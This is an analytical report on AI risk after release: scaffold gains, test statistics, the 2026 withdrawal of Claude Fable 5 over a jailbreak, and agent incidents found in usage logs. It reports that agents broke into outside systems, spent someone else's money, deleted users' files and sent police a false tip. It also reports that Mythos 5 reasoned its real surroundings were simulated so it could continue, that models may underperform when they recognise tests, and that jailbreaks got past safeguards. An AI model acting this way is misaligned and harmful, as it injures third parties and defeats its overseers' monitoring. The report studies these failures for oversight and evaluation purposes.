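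Outsiders can make a model much more capable for little money. Wei and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model, on a set of beginners' hacking exercises, where it solved an average of 58% in a single attempt. With less than $36 of computing, they raised its success rate by more than 40%, to over 80%. In the most effective method, the model rewrote its own task instructions after each failure, without any change to its weights. The model had several attempts at each exercise for the higher figure but only one for the baseline, so some of the gain comes from trying again. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on its own successful attempts, but that changes the weights and so produces a different model.

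*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) is the most systematic comparison of scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds, three times per question. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. Another writes a full plan before it starts, and the third divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by 6.

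A software defect crashed many of the Opus runs in the two more elaborate scaffolds. Starace excluded those runs from the 28-point gap, and counting them as failures reduces it to 14 points. Part of the gap may also come from the tools, because ReAct had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds. On the harder questions, Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than Anthropic's smaller models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffold.

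METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, found no gain from two well-known commercial scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.5 in plain ReAct with the same model in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in METR's own Triframe scaffold with GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. METR resampled its results many times to see whether the differences could be due to chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what chance would give, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Each model had the same budget in both scaffolds, 8 million tokens for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. When METR gave Opus 32 million tokens in Claude Code, the preliminary result was barely different.

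These findings are consistent with the others because METR compared scaffolds that were already good, and because Claude Code and Codex are built for people who check in on the work, while METR's agents worked alone. METR's time horizon estimates are also uncertain enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Determining whether a new scaffold has made an old model more dangerous therefore requires testing the model with that scaffold.

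### A grid of old models and new scaffolds

A provider or auditor can organise these tests as a grid, with a row for each model still in use and a column for each scaffold. Every cell uses the same tasks, scoring and token budget. When a promising scaffold or tool appears, the tester adds a column for it and tests the existing models with it. The invented example below has two models and two scaffolds.

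| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 10% | 20% |
| Newer model | 30% | 45% |

A tester who ran only the older model in the old scaffold and the newer model in the new one would see a rise from 10% to 45%, but couldn't tell how much came from the model and how much from the scaffold. The full grid shows that the newer model does 20 points better than the older one in the old scaffold, and that the new scaffold adds 10 points to the older model and 15 to the newer one. The 10-point gain in the top row matters most for the risk of the model already on the market, and most testing of new products never measures it.

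Starace's study used a grid of this kind. Starace fitted a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty, and tested whether a scaffold's effect depends on the AI model inside it. The effect differed between AI models, and the difference was statistically significant however Starace treated the crashed runs. A tester therefore can't measure a scaffold's gain on the newest model and assume that older models gain as much.

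Old results can also go out of date, because websites and software change and a provider may alter the model behind an endpoint. The tester should therefore rerun a few of the old cells when adding each new column. If the older model now scores 15% in the old scaffold instead of 10%, something other than the new scaffold has changed.

At AISI's average of $10 a run, 200 attempts cost $2,000 per cell, so trying a new scaffold on five older models at one budget setting costs only about $10,000. If the tester updates the grid every three months, a new scaffold waits six weeks on average before testing begins. Tests of a closed model can stop once the provider has withdrawn it everywhere, but tests of an open model have to continue indefinitely because its weights remain in circulation.

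A score at a single budget is not enough, because the best budget for comparing models is a poor one for finding their limits. AISI's usual cap of 2.5 million tokens keeps results comparable from year to year, but the institute acknowledges that it understates what models can do. A long run provides both figures. It also shows whether the score was still rising when the run stopped. McFadyen and colleagues calculate this from the score at the limit and the score at half the limit:

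growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

If a model solves 40% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, the growth is 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase in budget. Growth below 1 point is classed as weak. At 10 points, the score is clearly a lower limit on the model's capability.

### Attempts are not the same as tasks

A tester needs about 200 independent attempts with each scaffold to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 10% to 20%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Repeating tasks saves the expense of building more long ones, but attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so running 20 tasks ten times each provides less information than 200 independent attempts. In the extreme case, an agent always solves two of the 20 tasks and never solves the other 18, so the 180 attempts after the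 first at each task add no information.

The usual correction divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of attempts per task and r is the correlation between them. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 200 attempts give about as much information as 36 independent ones. For the same reason, Starace calculated margins of error by resampling whole questions, with all their attempts, instead of individual attempts.

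Giving both scaffolds the same tasks helps, because differences in difficulty cancel out. METR makes a similar argument in reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. METR says its wide margins of error come largely from uncertainty about the set of tasks, so differences between models are generally still significant.

Testing both scaffolds on the same tasks doesn't remove the variation in how much the new scaffold helps with each task. Suppose success rises from 10% to 20% because two of the 20 tasks went from never solved to always solved. The evidence for a general improvement would rest on those two tasks, however many times the tester repeated all 20. If the two scaffolds were equally likely to do better on any task where they differ, the new one would do better on both a quarter of the time.

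Evidence is scarcest for the long tasks that matter most for risk. AISI's hacking suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and METR concedes in its reply that it has too few long tasks to measure Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon accurately. Some tests have also become too easy. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all six long tasks every time, even with the small budget, so a better scaffold could not raise its score on them. A fixed set of tasks therefore needs to include some that today's models always fail.

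### Safety margins and when they run out

A provider can allow for later gains by acting before a model reaches the level the provider considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer. Their example is a 2023 Anthropic policy that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in just 10% of attempts, and a capability threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. Protective measures would therefore begin while success was still rare.

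A margin can also be a period of time. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether three months of better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher. Five said this was likely or had already happened. Anthropic contacted all five, found that they had meant something else or had become more pessimistic, and reported the result as none out of 16. It doesn't describe a similar check on the 11 who had said no, so the follow-up could only lower the count. Taken at face value, the survey covers the model until about May 2026, and a provider still offering it after that needs a new estimate.

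Suppose a provider sets its danger level at 50% success on a set of tasks and releases a model that scores 20%. Some months later, a rerun with a new scaffold gives 35%, so half of the gap to the danger level appears to have closed. With 200 independent attempts, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, and the true figure is probably below 42%. If the 200 attempts cover only 20 tasks and give only as much information as 36 independent attempts, the margin of error grows to about 16 points. The true figure could then be 51%, so the provider can no longer rule out that the model has reached the danger level. A cautious provider would act when the upper end of the range reaches the danger level, accepting that some of these alarms will be false.

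Cheaper computing can also shrink a margin, even without any new technique. On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the score. If each doubling adds 3 points, a tenfold fall in price adds about 10, because the same money then buys ten times as many tokens, or about 3.3 doublings. No one announces such a change, so a provider that reruns its tests only when a new scaffold appears would miss it.

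A test can measure how far a model remains from a threshold only if the model can still fail it. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability, and the company said it would probably stop using them. After the 427-fold speedup, Anthropic described the margin to its threshold as "unclear" and expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. Rerunning the same tests with a better scaffold would add little to that judgement.

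METR has faced the related problem of how far an assessment of one model covers the next. After testing GPT-5, it judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. It later tested a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and again rated it a low-risk improvement. But its estimate of the new model's time horizon at 50% reliability ranged from 75 to 350 minutes, and a range that wide makes it hard to tell how much of a margin an improvement has used.

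### What a rerun can miss

A rerun that finds no gain doesn't rule one out, because good elicitation takes skilled work and testers put more of it into some models than others. Starace notes that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks adapting scaffolds for two of the models in its main study of time horizons and put less effort into the rest. An attacker with a single target may work harder on it than a tester with a grid of 20 cells to fill. Wei and colleagues left out several obvious improvements, such as web browsing and having a person read through the failures.

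This objection limits what a tester can conclude from an unchanged score, but a higher score is just as informative. If an old model scores 10% in last year's scaffold and 20% in this year's, on a large enough set of tasks, the earlier estimate was too low for today's conditions, even if a better tester could have reached 30%. A provider can also check a tester's skill by handing over an old model without revealing the best score anyone has achieved with it. A team that reaches only half of that score is likely to miss gains on other models.

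A score can rise or fall without a change in the model's capability. The answers to the GAIA questions that Starace used are public, so an agent with a new search tool might find them online. Starace planned to check for this with questions whose answers are secret, but did not do so. METR had to rescore some runs because its scoring program had rejected correct answers that contained extra spaces, an error that would have made one scaffold look worse than it was. METR also searched the runs for cheating. A tester has to read a sample of the successes and failures before attributing a change in score to the model's capability.

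A model's ability to recognise tests causes a different problem, mainly when a test measures its propensity to misbehave. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of situations that it takes to be real and in 1% of those that it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30% of the tests, its measured rate is 7.3%. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 1.9%. The measured rate has fallen by about three quarters, but the model's behaviour in real use has not changed.

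The scaffold affects how easily a model can tell that it is being tested, so its behaviour in tests may change even when its weights don't. GPT-5 in Codex ended many of METR's runs by offering further help to a user who did not exist, which METR took as a sign that the model hadn't realised it was in an automated test. The same model might behave differently in a scaffold that made this obvious. The format of the questions can matter too. Starace cites a study by Gringras of 62,808 test runs, which found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same.

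Capability scores have a similar weakness, since a model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly. A tester can record how often the model mentions being tested in each cell of the grid, and distrust any improvement in conduct that comes with more of these remarks. This method misses any suspicions the model doesn't write down. It is better to compare the model's conduct in tests with its conduct in real work, which the provider can look for in its usage logs.

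## A disputed alarm: the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Like a better scaffold, a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) can raise a model's risk without changing its weights. In June 2026, a newly discovered jailbreak led the US government to force a released AI model off the market for the first time. The model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, had been public for three days, and people still dispute whether its risk had changed at all.

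### What testers knew at release

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Mythos 5, which lacked the safeguards against hacking, went only to members of Project Glasswing, a program in which selected companies use Anthropic's strongest models to find and fix flaws in important software. Fable 5 was available to everyone. Anthropic used classifiers (smaller AI systems) to detect requests to Fable 5 on certain subjects, including hacking and biology, and send them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also kept business customers' data for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

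Anthropic said at launch that it probably couldn't rule out jailbreaks completely. Its main concern was universal jailbreaks, which let someone use a model as if it had no safeguards, rather than narrow ones, which unlock only a particular behaviour. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that outsiders made about 100,000 attempts in a public contest and found two narrow jailbreaks but no universal one. In Anthropic's automated tests, which used mostly simple hacking tasks, 5.4% of attacks on Fable 5 succeeded, compared with 56.6% on Opus 4.8.

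The UK's AISI got further, developing a jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the jailbreak to some multi-step harmful actions, but not to a complete attack. AISI warned that its testing window was too short to measure how robust the safeguards were. Anthropic published these results with the model. According to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had also told the government about the release several times and met no objection.

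### From report to shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 after its release and found a way to make it identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials on another subject. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models. Axios reports that at least five other companies, which it does not name, called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

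Accounts of 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both versions down within 90 minutes, and was given no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export-control directive, which it described that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off everyone by about 10 p.m.

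The first signal reached the government two days after the release, and the shutdown came a day later, but resolving the dispute took much longer. Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, and the talks reached an impasse two days later. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Mythos 5 return for "certain trusted partners" on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

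### The government's grounds

The government published neither the directive nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted at the time. Most of what is known comes from anonymous officials. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic should have fixed the jailbreak or paused access, but had dismissed it as an isolated finding.

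Fortune (2026) also lists a concern about unauthorized Chinese access. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a government-approved list of 111 that were to get Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Other reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

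The directive makes more sense as a response to concern about who had access to the models than to concern about the jailbreak. It covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, although Mythos 5 users did not need a way around Fable 5's hacking safeguards, and Mythos 5 came back first despite being less protected. The directive would also have left the jailbreak available to every American if Anthropic had been able to identify foreign users. Amazon's report may therefore have prompted controls that some officials already wanted.

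Some critics suspected a political motive because Anthropic had been in a long dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Adam Thierer, quoted in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), said the administration's priority now seemed to be "taking down Anthropic". But the Center for American Progress, a strong critic of the administration, accepts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the action may have been legitimate.

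### Had the risk changed?

Amazon found a weakness that Fable 5 probably had from the start, since nobody has reported a change to the model or its safeguards between 9 and 12 June. The question is whether finding it should have raised the estimate of the model's risk.

That depends partly on how surprising the finding was. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance that someone finds a narrow jailbreak in the first week is 90% if the safeguards are as strong as Anthropic believed, and 99% if they are much weaker. The ratio is 1.1, so finding one is almost no evidence of weaker safeguards. For a universal jailbreak, the chances might be 2% and 20%, a ratio of 10. Anthropic had publicly predicted narrow jailbreaks, and its testers had already found some. AISI's partial success before the launch looks like a stronger warning than Amazon's report, but nobody withdrew the model because of it.

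It also depends on what the jailbreak let people do. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight other models Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

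Anthropic's 12 June statement described only the identification of minor, known flaws and did not mention the exploit code, but this kind of code was central to Amazon's concerns, according to people quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The later comparison is therefore much better evidence than the first statement.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and called the directive misguided in a post for the company. She told Axios that the researchers had asked for the kind of help defenders routinely need. According to CyberScoop, other experts also disputed that anyone had reached dangerous new capabilities. By 14 June, more than 40 security leaders had signed an open letter in which they argued that other leading models had the same issue and that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers (Axios,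 *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

This support is less independent than it looks. Moussouris received the report from Anthropic and seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it, so the other signatories probably relied on descriptions of it. Several lead security companies, which have their own reasons for wanting access to strong models.

### The baseline for comparison

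Anthropic bases its argument on added risk, which is what attackers can do with the model beyond what they can do without it. This is a sensible way to decide whether to withdraw a model, because withdrawing it achieves little if attackers can switch to an equally useful one.

However, Anthropic's published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report. It shows that finding those flaws took no special ability, but not that the technique would fail on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. A stronger test would use tasks that weaker models usually fail, and compare Opus 4.8, Fable 5 with the jailbreak, and Mythos 5:

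share unlocked = (Fable 5 with jailbreak − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

Suppose Opus 4.8 solves 10 of 100 hard tasks and Mythos 5 solves 60. If Fable 5 solves 12 with the jailbreak, the technique has unlocked 4% of the 50-task difference, and the safeguards have largely held. If it solves 45, the technique has unlocked 70%.

The official who spoke of the Mythos bar was making a different comparison, based on what the safeguards were holding back rather than what had got through. That is a reasonable starting point when nobody knows how large the gap in the safeguards is, but it becomes less persuasive once someone has measured it.

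The answer also depends on the date. About a week before Fable 5's release, Anthropic predicted that other companies could release models as capable as Mythos, with fewer protections, within 6 to 12 months. Once such models were available, even a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 might add little to what attackers could already do, although Fable 5 itself would be no safer.

A baseline that moves with the market can also hide a steady rise in risk. If each new model lets attackers do 10% more than the best one before it, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attackers can do about 2.6 times as much. A provider can guard against this by also keeping a fixed reference, as with a control chart. A related problem arises when two providers each defend their own model by pointing to the other's. Neither then has a reason to act, even if withdrawing both models would reduce the risk.

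### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores to find its level.

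| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond their existing tools | No gain in Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | It works on more kinds of target and task | Several flaws, and exploit code for one |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes less skill and effort to turn into an attack | Took several steps; no known attack |
| Discoverability | Attackers can find or obtain it more easily | Unpublished, but "relatively simple" according to Anthropic |

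A jailbreak that gives attackers no capability gain is rated CJS-0, and the other criteria are not scored. Anthropic's evidence would put Amazon's finding at that level. But if the technique gave attackers even a small gain, the other criteria would count too, and its simplicity would make it more serious. The rating therefore depends on whether there was any gain, which is the point in dispute. Anthropic, whose model was withdrawn, led the drafting of the scale.

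Reviewers can raise a level above the calculated one but can't lower it, which limits the danger of ratings that are too low. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if no fix was likely soon.

Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today every security scanner detects the flaw, so a jailbreak with the same result would be rated CJS-0. Ratings therefore need a date, because an old one may be too high if other tools have caught up, or too low if the technique also works on a newer, more capable model.

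### What the fix cost

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says the information in the remaining cases isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which belongs to the department that issued the directive, tested the original and updated safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic gives no figures from these tests, and a good overall result would not prove that the gap Amazon found was harmless.

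The 99% figure applies to one technique, which an attacker could vary or repeat. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that blocks a prompt once will probably block it again. A provider can also check its logs for long runs of blocked requests from one user.

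The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic doesn't say how much more often. If it diverted an extra 1% of 10 million daily coding sessions, 100,000 sessions a day would go to a weaker model unnecessarily. The filters were already strict at launch, when one security researcher complained that even a request to "write secure code" triggered them. Anthropic had chosen to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Moussouris had predicted that any attempted fix would only weaken the model for defenders, and the extra false alarms partly support that prediction.

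Anthropic later relaxed a different filter. At launch, Fable 5 had passed almost all biology questions to the weaker model. In August, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier reduced these transfers by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from experts, then checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. An outsider who only counted refusals would have seen Fable 5 suddenly answer more biology questions. They would have needed to test dangerous questions separately to learn whether the filter had become more precise or weaker.

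### The executive order and de facto licensing

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, using a threshold based on classified tests of hacking ability. The order says that nothing in this part authorizes mandatory licensing. It also sets out no procedure for reassessing a model that is already public, as Claude Fable 5 was when the directive was issued.

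The directive relied on other powers. According to Just Security, the most likely basis is a 2018 export-control law that lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company it needs a licence. The department has used this power fairly regularly for exports of computer chips to China, but never so broadly. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground" because these powers were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible statutory basis.

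In practice, companies began to wait for permission. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration cleared it for general release. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the two cases as proof that the supposedly voluntary program had become compulsory approval. The Center for American Progress agrees and wants Congress to set clear rules, with review by the courts. OpenAI consented, so this isn't formal licensing, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

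The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the public still didn't know which models it covered. This secrecy makes monitoring harder because providers can't test in advance for the findings that would trigger a withdrawal if they don't know what those findings are. The prospect of a sudden ban may also discourage people from reporting jailbreaks. An Amazon engineer told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues joked that their company had "snitched".

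### Weighing a false alarm against a missed one

Amazon was right that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed, but no published evidence shows that this gave the public Mythos-level hacking ability. If the alarm was about that ability, it was probably false. The government's decision to lift the controls doesn't settle the question, because it could have lifted them whether the new classifier had removed a real danger or there had never been one.

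A government may still be right to act on an alarm that turns out to be false. Let p be the probability that a jailbreak is dangerous, H the expected harm per day from leaving a dangerous one open, and C the cost of withdrawing the model for a day, including the work that defenders lose. If the only choices are to withdraw the model or do nothing, withdrawal is better when

p × H > C

If H is 50 times C, withdrawal is worthwhile whenever p is above 2%. At exactly 2%, 49 of every 50 withdrawals would be false alarms, yet withdrawing would on average be no worse than leaving the model available.

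The calculation changes if a partial response is available. Suppose a temporary filter that sends every request about software flaws to a weaker model would prevent 90% of the harm while causing 5% of the losses that a withdrawal would cause.

| Probability that the jailbreak is dangerous | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.1% | Leave the model as it is |
| About 0.1% to 19% | Add the temporary filter |
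| Above 19% | Withdraw the model |

A filter that prevents 90% of the harm raises the threshold for withdrawal from 2% to 19%, because withdrawing the model would then prevent only the remaining 10% and still sacrifice almost as much as it would without the filter. Fable 5 was well suited to such a filter because it already passed some requests to Opus 4.8.

Whether a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model also depends on its type. Anthropic says that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. A rule that required withdrawing a model whenever someone found one would eventually remove every model it applied to, whether dangerous or not. The government's final decision was less strict and allowed Fable 5 back with a classifier that still lets a small fraction of attempts through.

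The government had first demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models, according to Herrera and Nolan. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, and its later tests support that view. But officials had no comparable results when they made their decision. A temporary filter might have allowed time to get them while most people kept using the model.

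## Agent incidents of 2026 and what usage logs showed

The warning about Fable 5 came from another company, but a provider can also look for problems in its own usage logs. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents in which their agents broke into outside systems, spent money or sent false information without permission. The companies had usually logged the agents' actions, but often didn't find the incidents in the logs until weeks or months later.

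### Signals in the logs

A provider can count the requests and replies that its safety filters flag or block. A higher count may mean more attackers, but a stricter filter or one persistent user can also raise it. The number of banned accounts is just as ambiguous, because stricter enforcement raises it even if users behave as before, and one banned person may open several new accounts.

An agent's record of tool actions is often more informative than its final answer. An agent that creates an account, deletes many files or contacts an address outside its test network leaves a trace, even if its answer looks normal. AINews reports that OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to review the full session, including the agent's reasoning, assign a severity level within 30 minutes of the end, and alert security staff to possible anomalies. OpenAI also checks customers' agents and can stop a conversation. In its developer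 guide, *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI warns that a flag shows only that the agent's actions need review, and that the check can miss problems or flag legitimate work.

User reports include both formal complaints and users' replies to the model. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find misbehaviour from users' responses, such as an angry correction. The method can find faults that nobody thought of in advance, but it doesn't work on automated tests because they have no user to respond.

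Where staff may not read conversations, a model can summarise each one, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and staff see only groups large enough to protect individuals' privacy. This might show a provider that requests for help scanning networks had doubled in a week. The minimum group size also hides rare events. If the minimum is 100 users, staff may never see a campaign run from five accounts.

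### How long the incidents took to surface

| Incident | Arose in | Event | Provider's first signal | Confirmation | Notice to those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Cybersecurity test | January | August | August | By 9 September |
| Three Claude models break into three organizations | Cybersecurity tests | April onwards | 23 July | 24 July | 27 July |
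| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | Internal run | 19 June | By 12 August | 15 September | 10 September |
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Cybersecurity test | July | After others had contained it | By 21 July | Already aware |
| GPT-5.6 deletes developers' files | Customer use | By 12 July | Developers' reports | Unknown | Already aware |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | Automated test | 18 July | Unknown | Unknown | 7 October |

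The Medicare case has the most detailed timeline because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was assigned to research medical spending and ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent retrieved public and non-public data from a Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

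OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it after about 36 hours. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Detection therefore accounts for at most 54 of the 88 days between the breach and the confirmation, and better monitoring could not have shortened the other 34.

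Anthropic's Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the people concerned were not notified for 81 days. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to 7 October. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a page about the murder, it claimed to have seen someone matching the description, although the page contained none.

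Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions forbade logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. A monitor that checked only for breaches of those instructions could have missed the incident. The police system marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it, and the police had no reason to contact Anthropic.

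#### Searching old test runs

On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, prompted by this disclosure, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for break-ins, as it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It searched 141,006 runs, found three incidents by the next day and contacted the victims the following Monday. The two organizations it could reach had not noticed the break-ins.

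That search missed a batch of transcripts (records of whole runs). In August, while collecting material for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

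In October, however, Anthropic disclosed further cases in which Claude models had exploited flaws in outside servers, according to Bot Mutiny. The larger search may not have covered those runs, or it may have missed them or rated them as less serious.

#### When outsiders noticed first

The Hugging Face break-in lasted for days. According to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. In another case, OpenAI's agents posted on a German software developers' wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, so anyone who looked could see the change.

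OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it in September. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks but that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The public can therefore learn of an incident much later than people at the company do.

In the one case from customer use, customers noticed the damage themselves. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident monitor, cites several developers who said the model had deleted their data without permission. It is weak evidence of how often this happened because it doesn't give the number of affected users or the model's total number of users.

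### Signals that misled

OpenAI overlooked some incidents for months, even though it had a monitor that could rate a session within half an hour. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes a model that spent money from someone else's cryptocurrency wallet during a test on 26 June. OpenAI discovered this in September. The company has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, so some of that traffic was evidently unmonitored before.

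Anthropic had a similar gap. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had finished. If such a sample contained 5% of runs, it would have a 5% chance of including an incident confined to one run, and about a 19% chance of including at least one run from an incident spread over four. Three of Anthropic's four incidents were each confined to a single run.

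A monitor can also misjudge an incident when it has the right transcript. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were real. Anthropic later checked the old transcripts with new monitors that read the models' reasoning. The monitors caught the other incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5 because they accepted its reasoning.

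The same reasoning misled Anthropic's staff. In July the company described the break-ins as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. It then reran the models from points within the transcripts with stronger signs that the systems were real, and Mythos 5 mostly continued. By 9 September Anthropic had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. This reassessment took almost seven weeks, after a day spent confirming the break-ins.

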